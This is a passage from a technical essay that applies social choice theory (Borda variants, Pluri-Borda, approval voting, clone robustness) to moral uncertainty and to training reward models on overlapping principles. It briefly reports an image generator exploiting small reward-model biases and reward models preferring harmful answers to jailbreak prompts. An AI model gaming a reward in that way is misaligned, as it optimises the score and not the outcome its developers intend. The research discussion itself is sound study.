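Nehring takes the weights from the rankings, so he doesn't need to find the options' sizes. He calls any rule that maximises a weighted sum of majority margins a generalised Borda rule. An option is beaten if some other option, or some lottery over options, does better against every option on the list. Nehring's justification for these rules is a proof that an option is unbeaten exactly when some weights give it the highest weighted sum. The weights must still be chosen well.

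His proposal, Pluri-Borda, weights each option by the share of voters who rank it first. When the voters are moral theories, comparisons against an option count in proportion to the agent's credence in the theories that rank it first. If two theories are drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's credences, an option's score rises with the probability that the first theory ranks it above the second theory's top option.

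| Case | Option | Weight | Pluri-Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Doing nothing | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| | Flicking | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| | Pushing | 0 | −0.40 |
| 60/40 | A | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| | B | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| | B2 | 0 | −0.52 |

In the 60/40 case, B still beats B2 unanimously, but no voter ranks B2 first, so that win has no weight and A still wins. In the trolley case, splitting the switch gives utilitarianism two equal favourites. Nehring assumes rankings without ties, but the natural extension is to divide utilitarianism's 0.4 between the two flicks. All the scores then stay the same, so Pluri-Borda is stable here, but its verdict, like that of ranked pairs, is that Sophie should do nothing.

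Nehring shows that two conditions uniquely determine these weights. The first is that an option gets no weight if every voter prefers some other option to it. The second is that when two groups of voters merge, the merged group's weights are the average of the two groups' weights, in proportion to the groups' sizes. If all voters have the same ranking, the first condition puts all the weight on their favourite. Any electorate can be divided into such groups, so the second condition gives each option a weight equal to the share of voters who rank it first.

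### What Pluri-Borda gives up

Under Pluri-Borda, adding inferior or evenly matched copies of an option doesn't change the result, but adding other kinds of copies can.

| Weight (%) | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 52 | A, B, C |
| 24 | B, C, A |
| 24 | C, B, A |

Without C, A beats B by 52 to 48. With C, the Pluri-Borda scores are about 0.02 for A and 0.10 for B, so B wins even though a majority ranks A first. C now has weight because some voters rank it first, and B does much better against C than A does.

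The effect is smaller than under Borda. One extra version can reverse only majorities below 56.25 per cent, and no number of versions can reverse a majority of two-thirds or more. Nehring defends the result because B's strong showing against C is real information about B. He also proves that some clone can alter the result of any rule that gives some weight to every voter's favourite and changes its weights continuously as the votes change. Fixed sizes meet both conditions, so no measure that gives every option a positive size can make Borda fully independent of clones.

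More strangely, an option can lose because it gained support. If the last group in the example moves B above C, nobody ranks C first, so C loses all its weight and A wins instead of B. Nehring accepts this. He thinks that the intuition that more support can't hurt assumes everything else stays the same, and that here the change in the votes is a good reason to change the weights.

MacAskill and colleagues could not accept it so easily, because Pluri-Borda also violates Updating Consistency. In this example an agent hears new arguments for T1 and keeps her other credences in the same proportions:

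| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | C, A, B, D | 2/11 | 4/13 |
| T2 | D, B, C, A | 4/11 | 4/13 |
| T3 | A, D, B, C | 3/11 | 3/13 |
| T4 | B, A, C, D | 2/11 | 2/13 |

Before the change, A wins with 0.066 to B's 0.041. Afterwards, B wins with 0.077 to A's 0.059, even though T1 ranks A above B. The extra credence in T1 adds weight to contests against C, T1's top-ranked option, and B does far better than A in those contests.

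Weighting options by fixed sizes therefore preserves Updating Consistency but leaves Borda vulnerable to inferior copies, while weighting them by support does the reverse. In a training program, Pluri-Borda also takes little compute, because only responses that some model ranks first have weight.

Neither repair removes the influence of redundant voters. With four other reward models and eight responses of equal size, a model under size weighting still needs 29 entries to guarantee that its favourite wins, the same number as under ordinary Borda. Under Pluri-Borda, eight entries are enough, because each repeated entry counts in both the contests and the weights.

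Nehring does not claim that his weights are ideal and considers the best choice an open question. He also discusses weights taken from a maximal lottery. These make the rule fully independent of clones and ensure that it elects any option that beats all the others head to head. But such an option gets all the weight, which Nehring thinks ignores too many informative comparisons. When no such option exists, at least three options tie for first place.

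### Counting approvals

Approval voting has no contests, so it avoids the question of how much each one should count. Each voter marks every option as acceptable or not, and the option with the most approvals wins. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* suggests that all normative theories provide this much information, because a theory that guides choice must at least separate permissible options from impermissible ones. Tarsney notes that approval voting on these verdicts amounts to My Favourite Option.

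If each theory judges an option on its own merits, adding a copy cannot change any other option's approvals. In the 60/40 case, if each side approves only of what it prefers, A has 60 per cent approval and each version of B has 40, however many versions there are. Approval voting also satisfies Updating Consistency, since a theory that approves of an option also approves of everything it ranks higher.

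This protection disappears if acceptability depends on the other options. A maximising theory permits only the best option available, so adding a slightly better copy makes the original impermissible. Theories that prefer different versions of an option can then split its support. A rule that approves the top half of a list is also vulnerable to copies. With four options, A, B and two inferior copies of B, the 60 per cent would approve of A and B and the 40 per cent would approve of B and its better copy, so B would win unanimously.

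Approval voting also discards much of the information in a ranking. In the Judge case, if every theory approves only of its favourite option, conviction wins with 35 per cent of Julia's credence. If common-sense morality and the deontological theory both permit a retrial, the retrial wins with 65 per cent. The result depends on which options each theory counts as permissible. Many moral theories distinguish permissible from impermissible options, but a reward model trained only on comparisons has no such threshold. A developer would have to add one for each principle, and two nearly identical responses could fall on opposite sides of it.

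## Experiments with near-duplicate responses in preference data

A language model asked the same question many times usually gives a few different answers, each in many wordings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the number of wordings of each answer in a dataset depends partly on how developers sampled and filtered the responses. If training a reward model amounts to a Borda count, that number can affect which answer the reward model scores highest.

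### How fitting one reward becomes a Borda count

Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

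The model assumes that all the choices reflect a single set of rewards, but real choices come from people who disagree or judge by different principles. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single reward fitted to such mixed data ranks responses by their average win rate, the probability that a random judge prefers the response to a random alternative. This win rate is a Borda score on a different scale, because a win probability of *p* corresponds to a majority margin of 2*p* − 1.

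This happens because the rewards predict an average win rate for each response, and at the best fit this prediction must equal the average in the data. Otherwise, a small change to that response's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the response with the higher average in the data gets the higher reward.

Principles can also be treated as the judges. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, people chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no label showing which criterion each person used, so each principle is in effect like a vote weighted by its share of the comparisons.

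Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half of the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4 per cent of the prompts. One trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7 per cent, and one trained on both halves for 25.1 per cent. Training on both halves therefore blends the two principles, but many rules besides Borda would also give a result between the two extremes.

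Their synthetic test uses the numbers from 0 to 1 as options. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option of 0.8 or more is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a coin toss hidden from the reward model. The option 0.9 therefore has a higher average value (0.9) than the option 0.79, but it beats a random opponent only about half the time, while 0.79 does so 89 per cent of the time. The learned rewards closely followed the win rates instead of the average values.

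Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's average win rate is its average percentile among all the options. Extra copies of a response therefore raise the percentile of any response that beats it, even though that response is no better than before. A student's percentile rises in the same way when weaker students join the class.

### Conditions for the result

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between uniformly random pairs and assumes that training can adjust each response's reward independently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a more general version in which responses come from any fixed distribution and each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears.

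A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so changing its score for one response also changes its scores for others. The survey describes a proof that this can make a reward model score a response above one that every annotator prefers, which never happens with a Borda count.

Many developers also collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Training then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the 60/40 case, A beats B and B's inferior copy, so Copeland's rule elects A with or without the copy. But Copeland's rule is still not clone-proof. In Hiring Decision, each of the three applicants wins one contest, so they tie. If a second graduate with the same CV as B applies, A wins two contests and gets the job.

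### Robustness to approximate clones

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts independence of clones to reward training. It represents each response as a list of numbers and measures how different two responses are by the distance between their lists. The list can be an embedding, which a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers.

A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ above zero, there is some distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

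- The new response and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other.
- No response that was already in the set has its reward changed by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data reflect the population's true win rates both before and after the addition, so it excludes changes that occur only because a larger dataset is less noisy. The definition is stricter than Tideman's test, which requires only that the winner stay the same.

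A developer can easily handle exact copies by merging their data before training. But merging doesn't solve the problem of near-copies, because the definition requires stability at every tolerance.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training is not robust. Their proof covers the usual regularised version, which adds a small penalty for large rewards so that a response that always wins doesn't get an infinite one. The counterexample has three responses and three types of annotator:

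| Share of annotators (%) | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, b, c |
| 30 | c, a, b |
| 30 | b, c, a |

These are the rankings from Hiring Decision with the applicants renamed, but the annotators now choose with some noise. Each type picks its first choice over its second 91 per cent of the time, and its first over its third 99 per cent of the time. Adding up each response's win probabilities, and counting one half for its contest with itself, gives these totals:

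| Responses in the data | a | b | c | Copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 | |
| Three and an exact copy of c | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

Adding a copy of c moves the highest reward from a to b, because b beats c 64 per cent of the time and a beats c only 45 per cent of the time. The distance between c and its copy is zero, so the method fails for every choice of ε.

### Weights from the space around a response

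To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Training then weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights.

They illustrate the weights with a unit square that has responses at three corners, then add a near-copy of the response at (1, 1).

| Position | Weight before | Weight after |
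|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes almost all of the original's weight because it lies between the original and most of the square. This uneven split does little harm, since annotators feel almost the same way about both responses. The pair's combined weight rises from 0.375 to 0.42, and this increase approaches zero as the copy moves closer to the original.

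Weighted training ranks responses by average win rate, with each opponent counted in proportion to its weight. MacAskill and his co-authors proposed the same rule for options with sizes, but here the sizes come from distances between texts. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if no annotator's reward changes faster than some fixed rate with the distance between responses. In their proof, adding a copy changes any reward by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the distance between the copy and the original.

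They also show that weighted training approximates training on every response in the space, with the nearest response in the data replacing each missing one. This is close to the Broad version of Borda, which MacAskill and his co-authors thought nobody could compute.

The guarantee depends on how distance between responses is measured. "Take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg" are almost the same text, but one could be sound advice and the other dangerous. If the embedding places them close together, annotators' rewards change abruptly over a short distance and the theorem's assumption may fail. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* says that developers using the method don't have to detect duplicates but must specify which responses count as close. They therefore still face the problem of option individuation when they choose an embedding.

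Other weights could work. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out general conditions for weights under which similar items share importance, and proposes a method for constructing them. Different clone-proof weights can still favour different responses, just as different sizes for Sophie's options lead to different verdicts.

### The "Describe Paris" study

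Procaccia and colleagues tested both training methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the descriptions and to play the annotators, who came in three types:

| Share of annotators (%) | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30 | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30 | Art | Food | Romance |

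Each of 1,000 comparisons used two topics drawn at random from food, art and romance, with repeats allowed. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description focusing on each topic and then, playing a randomly chosen annotator, picked between them. A second dataset of the same size added "restaurants" as a fourth topic. The annotators' instructions didn't change, so descriptions focusing on restaurants served as near-copies of those focusing on food.

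They then trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, and art had the highest once the data included restaurants. With weighted training, the average rewards were roughly the same on both datasets.

The annotators have the same rankings as in the counterexample, with romance as a, art as b and food as c, so the Borda result predicts this switch. Adding the fourth topic raises food's share of the descriptions from a third to a half. If annotators always chose by topic, and romance and art stayed equally common, art would overtake romance once food's share passed 40 per cent.

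The study shows that the effect can still occur with real text, a neural network and only one comparison per response. It provides little evidence of how often copies cause problems, because Procaccia and colleagues chose the topics and annotators to produce the effect. They acknowledge this and add that descriptions of Paris written without an assigned topic might not divide so sharply. They also note that their theorems assume enough comparisons between every pair of responses, which the study didn't have. They suggest first grouping similar responses so that each group appears in many comparisons.

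The weights were also rough estimates. Procaccia and colleagues drew 100,000 random points in a 1,500-dimensional space, about 50 for each description. They first sampled from a unit cube, which they say may include many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers. When they restricted the space to points closer to the actual descriptions, romance still came first on both datasets.

### Why noise protects against inferior copies

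In the 60/40 case, B still wins after sharing its size with its inferior copy B2, because it gets full credit for beating B2 unanimously. Procaccia and colleagues avoid this because their annotators choose with noise. If B's reward is only 0.01 higher than B2's, an annotator chooses B 50.25 per cent of the time, a margin of 0.005 instead of 1.

Suppose A has size 1/2, B and B2 have size 1/4 each, and A has a margin of 0.2 over both. If B's margin over B2 is 0.005, B's score is −0.2/2 + 0.005/4, or about −0.10, and A wins with a score of 0.10. For B to win, its margin over B2 would have to exceed 0.8, which means people would prefer B to B2 more than 90 per cent of the time, too often for B2 to be considered a near-copy.

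Noise stops a response from gaining much by beating its own copies, and weights stop its rivals from gaining by being compared with the same opponent twice. In the counterexample above, c and its copy are evenly matched, but the copy still changes the winner because the opponents have equal weights.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, find a related benefit of noise. They point out that a strict ranking doesn't show whether someone strongly prefers one option or is merely breaking a tie. They measure a rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. With strict choices, the distortion of any rule grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. With Bradley-Terry choices, Borda's distortion has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of options, so adding copies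 can't raise it indefinitely. The bound is higher when people's choices are more sensitive to small differences in utility, and so closer to a strict ranking.

Noise doesn't protect every rule equally. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but an approximate copy can, however close it is. For example, suppose a response beats every rival and so has a probability of 1. If a near-copy also beats those rivals, and 50.1 per cent of people prefer it to the original, the near-copy's probability becomes 1 and the original's falls to 0. This matters little if the two texts are interchangeable, but it violates the stability that Procaccia and colleagues require.

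### Ranking responses by reward model

Ranking responses by their reward scores removes this protection, because even a tiny gap between two scores becomes a full place in the ranking. *GOPO*, which trains language models on ranks, gives the best response in a batch 2 points and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly. In a batch of eight, adjacent responses are 0.57 points apart.

Suppose a reward model scores one response 0.9, another 0.1, and six near-identical responses between 0.500 and 0.505. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the common alternative to ranking, measures how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the batch average.

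| Response | Score | GRPO | *GOPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Six near-copies | 0.500 to 0.505 | −0.01 to 0.02 | −1.43 to 1.43 |
| Worst | 0.1 | −2.01 | −2 |

Under GRPO the near-copies are practically tied. Under *GOPO* the gap between the best and worst near-copies is more than two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst responses in the batch. Batches like this may be common, since *Expand and Prune* (2025) found that a large fraction of the rewards in a sampled group lie close to the group's average.

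*GOPO* is designed to amplify small differences. In a summarisation test with an eight-billion-parameter model, it reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts by step 100 of training, and the model from that step won 52 per cent of comparisons with the final GRPO model. Ranking therefore needn't make training worse overall. But these tests used a single reward model, and a Borda count with one voter always elects that voter's favourite, so the tests couldn't have shown a copy changing the winner.

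GRPO has a similar weakness when all the responses in a batch are near-copies of each other. The standard deviation of their rewards is then tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large ones. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this in image generation, where reward models often give similar images almost identical scores. The image generator learned to exploit small biases in those scores, and its images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another.

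Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with each image's win rate against the rest of its batch, using a model that compares two images directly. They report less exploitation of the reward and a 5.84 per cent overall gain on their own benchmark. A direct comparison may well be more reliable than the difference between two scores, but the model still has to pick a winner from each pair, even when the images are near-copies.

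The harm from such forced choices depends on whether the errors are random. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trained agents on simulated control tasks using only comparisons, and flipped 25 per cent of the verdicts. Training collapsed when the flips were spread over all comparisons but was barely affected when they were concentrated on near-ties. Random errors in comparing near-copies tend to cancel out over many batches, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer sentences, would not.

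The same distinction matters when several reward models vote. If their trivial differences in scoring cancel out, a near-copy has the same effect as a tied copy, but if they all score the same wording higher, the lower-scored version has the same effect as B2 in the 60/40 case. Overlap between reward models can therefore make duplicate responses more harmful.

### Soft ranks and ties within a tolerance

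One way to restore the protection is to count wins by probability. A soft Borda score replaces each voter's all-or-nothing contests with the win probabilities that its scores imply:

S(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ Σ_b [2Pᵢ(a beats b) − 1]

Here *c*ᵢ is the weight of reward model *i*, and Pᵢ comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. A large gap between two responses' scores counts as nearly a full win, and a gap of 0.01 counts as 0.005 of a win. The formula needs no extra parameter if the reward model's predicted probabilities are accurate. Otherwise, a developer can divide each model's scores by a constant that controls how much a given gap counts.

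A simpler method is to treat two responses as tied if their scores differ by less than a fixed tolerance. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines a measure of reward model error that can be used to assess this method. The error is 1 for reversing the true order of two responses, and one half for calling a tie when one is better or calling one better when they are tied. A reward model that can only guess between two near-copies has an expected error of one half. Declaring a tie therefore leaves the expected error unchanged if one response is better, and reduces it to zero if the two are equal.

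A tolerance ignores a gap just below it but counts one just above it as a full win. Soft ranks avoid this abrupt change. Both methods use the sizes of gaps, which ranking was meant to avoid, but they require only a rough idea of which gaps are small, and one reward model's large gaps don't have to be comparable with another's. Neither method works for a merely ordinal moral theory that ranks one copy below another, because that theory has no gap to measure.

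Language models used as judges often favour whichever response they see first, so comparing responses directly can introduce a false difference between them. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes a method that runs each comparison in both orders and combines the results, so two identical responses each get a win rate of exactly 0.5.

Soft ranks and ties do not solve the problem of repeated opponents. In Sophie's trolley case, all three theories rank the two flicks of the switch equally, but adding the second flick as an option still changes the verdict. A program that ranks sampled responses must therefore also weight the responses.

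### The sampling distribution as a measure

A response's win rate depends on its opponents. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explicitly defines win rate relative to an anchor distribution, from which the opponents are drawn. In the Borda count implicit in reward training, this distribution acts as the measure over options.

A reward model trained on a fixed dataset reflects how common each answer was when developers collected the data, while ranking within a batch depends on how common each answer is in the current model's responses. Yu proves that the expected reward from comparing a response with the rest of its batch is its win rate against the current model, so the frequencies that affect the reward change as the model learns.

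The Paris preferences show how large this effect can be. For annotators who always choose by topic, the table gives each topic's average majority margin against the sampled descriptions, in percentage points.

| Share of romance, art and food in the samples (%) | Romance | Art | Food | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 6.7 | 0 | −6.7 | Romance |
| 25, 25, 50 | 0 | 10 | −5 | Art |
| 70, 15, 15 | 3 | −22 | 8 | Food |

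When each topic makes up an equal share of the samples, training favours romance. But once romance makes up 70 per cent of the samples, food scores highest, because 60 per cent of annotators prefer food to romance. Changing the shares can therefore put each topic first, even if no annotator's preferences change. A reward model trained on a dataset with equal shares would keep favouring romance as the shares of the samples changed.

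In the 60/40 case, a changing measure can undo the harm from an inferior copy. B leads A only while B2 makes up more than 20 per cent of the samples. Every voter ranks B2 below B, so if training can make B2 rarer without making B rarer, A eventually moves ahead. But a language model may not be able to separate the two. If half of its B-like responses are slightly inferior versions, making B more common also makes those versions more common, and B keeps its lead.

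Distortion can also depend on how developers choose the pairs of responses. Developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues find that, under this requirement, standard reward training can have unbounded distortion if the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently. Nash learning from human feedback, which is designed to produce a maximal lottery, has the same low upper bound on distortion however the pairs are sampled.

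### Rewarding variety within a batch

Training can make a model's samples more alike. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) argues that GRPO makes the responses in a batch compete with each other and converge on one answer. On NoveltyBench, a test of varied output, models trained with GRPO lost their variety in every run, even though the reward multiplied quality by diversity. The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the batch. It kept responses diverse and scored higher than GRPO on the whole set, by 1.16 with two responses per batch and by 0.56 with eight.

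Other methods lower the reward of a response that resembles the rest of its batch. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) gives less weight to the rewards of redundant solutions to mathematical problems. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a method that multiplies a response's quality score by its average distance from the other responses.

These methods change the score of the repeated response, whereas Procaccia and colleagues change how much it counts as an opponent. This matters in a Borda count because, if a batch contains two copies of B, A still gets two wins against B even when B's own score is lowered. A reward for variety can also make an unusual but worse answer beat a good answer that the model gives often. Such a reward suits a developer who wants varied output, but it doesn't make the vote independent of clones.

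### Repeated principles in the same data

Weighting responses also doesn't change the voters' shares. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness each supply half of the comparisons. Suppose a developer adds a third set of the same size, labelled for "usefulness" by people who make almost the same choices as those judging helpfulness. The standard these two groups share then has two-thirds of the vote instead of half. If the new comparisons use the same responses, Procaccia and colleagues' weights don't change, because they depend only on the responses' positions.

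## Measuring how far reward models for different principles overlap

### A fourth model without a fourth value

Suppose a developer uses three reward models, trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, to choose among three responses. Each model gets one vote, and response x wins. The developer then adds a fourth model, trained to avoid toxicity, which ranks the responses exactly as the harmlessness model does.

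| Reward model | Ranking | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | x, y, z | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmlessness | z, y, x | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Honesty | x, z, y | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total for three models | | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Avoiding toxicity | z, y, x | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total for four models | | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Now z wins, although the fourth model adds no new value to the vote. If that model has weight *w*, the totals are 2 − 2*w* for x and 2*w* for z, so z wins once *w* is greater than one half. If the harmlessness and toxicity models share a single vote, x still wins by 2 to 0.

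Ranked pairs would not restore x either, because two of the four models rank x above z and the other two rank z above x.

*Not All Criteria Matter* gives a similar example for a rubric with equally weighted criteria. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to a medical diagnosis in which two blood tests may both come back positive because of the same inflammation, so a good doctor doesn't treat them as independent evidence.

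### Rank correlation and the effective number of voters

Spearman's rank correlation measures how alike two rankings are. For K responses without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (K(K² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a response's ranks in the two rankings. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average zero. In the table above, helpfulness and honesty differ only by swapping y and z, so their correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Harmlessness and avoiding toxicity have a correlation of 1.

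This measure suits a Borda vote because it equals the ordinary correlation between the two models' Borda scores. A developer would average it over many prompts. With two responses per prompt, each correlation is 1 or −1, so the average is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of prompts on which the models agree. If they agree on 80 per cent of prompts, the average is 0.6.

If *n* reward models have an average correlation of *r*, their effective number is

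*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five models with an average correlation of 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

The formula comes from averaging noisy measurements. Suppose each model's score is a true value plus an error, all the errors have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent models whose average would have the same error variance.

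Shen and colleagues prove a bound for rubrics that contains the same quantity. In simplified form, the probability that a weighted sum of criteria picks the worse of two responses is at most

exp(−½ (**w**·**μ**)² / **w**ᵀΣ**w**)

where **w** holds the weights, **μ** measures how strongly each criterion tends towards the right verdict, and Σ is the covariance of the errors. If all the criteria have the same weight, strength and noise, and every pair has the same correlation, the fraction is the effective number times μ²/σ². Five criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 therefore give no better guarantee than 1.5 independent ones.

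Reward models may not meet these conditions. The formula requires the correlation between errors, but a developer who doesn't know the right ranking can measure only the correlation between scores. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right.

Very different panels can also have the same average correlation. If four of five models are identical and the fifth is unrelated to them, six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have a correlation of 0. The average is 0.6 and the effective number is again about 1.5. One ranking then has four-fifths of the weight, so its top response always wins in a batch of up to four responses. If all ten pairs had a correlation of 0.6, no ranking would have that much control.

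The formula is misleading in the four-model case. The average correlation is −1/3 for the first three models and −1/4 for all four, so adding the duplicate raises the effective number from 9 to 16. Models that disagree cancel each other's votes, and the formula counts this as a large reduction in noise. A developer who relied on it would conclude that the duplicate had made the panel more diverse. The full table of pairwise correlations is more useful because it shows the correlation of 1 between harmlessness and avoiding toxicity.

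### Correlations measured before 2025

The clearest early figures come from human ratings, not from reward models. Annotators for *HelpSteer* (2023) and its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | *HelpSteer* | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
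| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

On the *HelpSteer2* figures, helpfulness and correctness together count as 1.03 voters, while helpfulness and verbosity count as 1.9. A developer who trained separate reward models on helpfulness and correctness would probably give two votes to nearly the same ranking.

But the same annotators rated both attributes, so a good overall impression of a response could have raised both ratings. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts. If some prompts are so hard that every response is both wrong and unhelpful, this raises the pooled correlation but doesn't affect a vote between responses to the same prompt.

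Other attributes overlap much less. *HelpSteer* also analysed ratings from the Open Assistant dataset, in which quality had a correlation of 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour.

Williams came closer to measuring overlap between principles, by correlating the choices GPT-3.5-Turbo made under each one. Besides those already mentioned, such as helpfulness and toxicity, the principles included ethicality, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness and detail. Williams showed the correlations in a heat map, described some as relatively strong, and noted that sycophancy was only weakly correlated with the rest. Because the choices were GPT-3.5-Turbo's, the correlations don't directly measure how alike the trained reward models are.

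Williams also tried seven ways of combining the reward models' scores, including a weighted sum, the median and the minimum, and could not distinguish the differences in results from noise. Heavy overlap could explain this, since almost any rule will select the same response when the models usually agree, but Williams did not test that explanation.

### Principles and rubric items since 2025

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer list of 185 principles, collected from sources including Anthropic's constitution for its language models, a public consultation and psychological research on values. Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, used each principle to choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations. The researchers then sorted the principles into six groups based on the correlations between these choices. One group concerns ethics, freedoms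 and rights, and another human safety and existential risk. The principles in a third group had so little in common that the researchers labelled it "diverse principles", so the six groups do not correspond to six values.

Kyrychenko and colleagues then used the same method to reduce Anthropic's 58 principles to 15, and trained one model on each list. The model trained on the short list scored higher at resisting jailbreaks (0.68 against 0.58), and the two were nearly equal at refusing misuse (0.69 against 0.70) and on tests of general ability. About three-quarters of the original list was therefore unnecessary for these purposes. Not all the dropped principles were repetitions, because the method also drops principles that don't belong consistently to one group.

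Language models often repeat themselves when they list criteria or principles. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that rubrics written by directly prompting a model contain criteria with overlapping meanings, and that most examples in existing datasets have at least seven criteria. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) grouped principles proposed by a language model and found that those within a group tended to express the same central idea in slightly different words.

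Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an example of overlapping criteria in *Rubric Dropout*. The prompt asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of the 16 criteria in its rubric reward the response for stating that the injury becomes less common after about age five. One of the three also requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit".

They also measured how much such criteria overlap, using eight prompts with 16 responses each. Removing a random half of the criteria removed only about 20 per cent of the variance in the reward, whereas it would have removed half if the criteria had been uncorrelated. Among criteria that some responses met and others did not, each removed criterion's strongest correlation with a remaining one averaged 0.41.

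The prompts came from a benchmark with about seven equally weighted criteria per prompt. If every pair of criteria had the same correlation, it would have to be about 0.3 to produce the 20 per cent figure, and the seven criteria would count as about 2.5 independent ones. Eight prompts are too few to treat this as typical. The responses also came from two models late in training, when one had started using templates.

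Some lists overlap less. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), annotators chose which of two responses better suited a particular user, and a reward model scored the responses on the five *HelpSteer2* attributes. None of the attributes correlated strongly with the annotators' choices. But in the easier comparisons, annotators chose the more verbose response 84 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.68. The low correlations pool all the responses, whereas the 84 per cent compares responses to the same prompt, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison within a prompt is the one that matters for a vote.

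### Models trained for the same purpose

These correlations are hard to interpret without knowing how closely two voters agree when they apply the same principle. Two studies report this agreement for pairs of responses, and the table converts their figures to rank correlations.

| Comparison | Agreement (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One language model applies a principle twice | 80.5 | 0.61 |
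| Two language models apply the same principle | 73 | 0.46 |
| Two helpfulness reward models with the same pretraining | 86 | 0.72 |
| Two helpfulness reward models with different pretraining | 81 | 0.62 |

The first two rows come from Clifford and colleagues, who counted only cases in which the principle applied according to both verdicts. The other rows come from *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), who pretrained a base model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data. The table shows their largest reward models, which have three billion parameters, small by current standards.

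If one language model applied a single principle five times, any two of the five sets of verdicts would have a correlation of about 0.61, and the five together would count as about 1.5 voters. A developer who measures a correlation of 0.6 between two principles therefore can't tell whether they are different values that usually agree or the same value measured with a lot of noise. Searching only for correlations close to 1 would miss many redundant voters.

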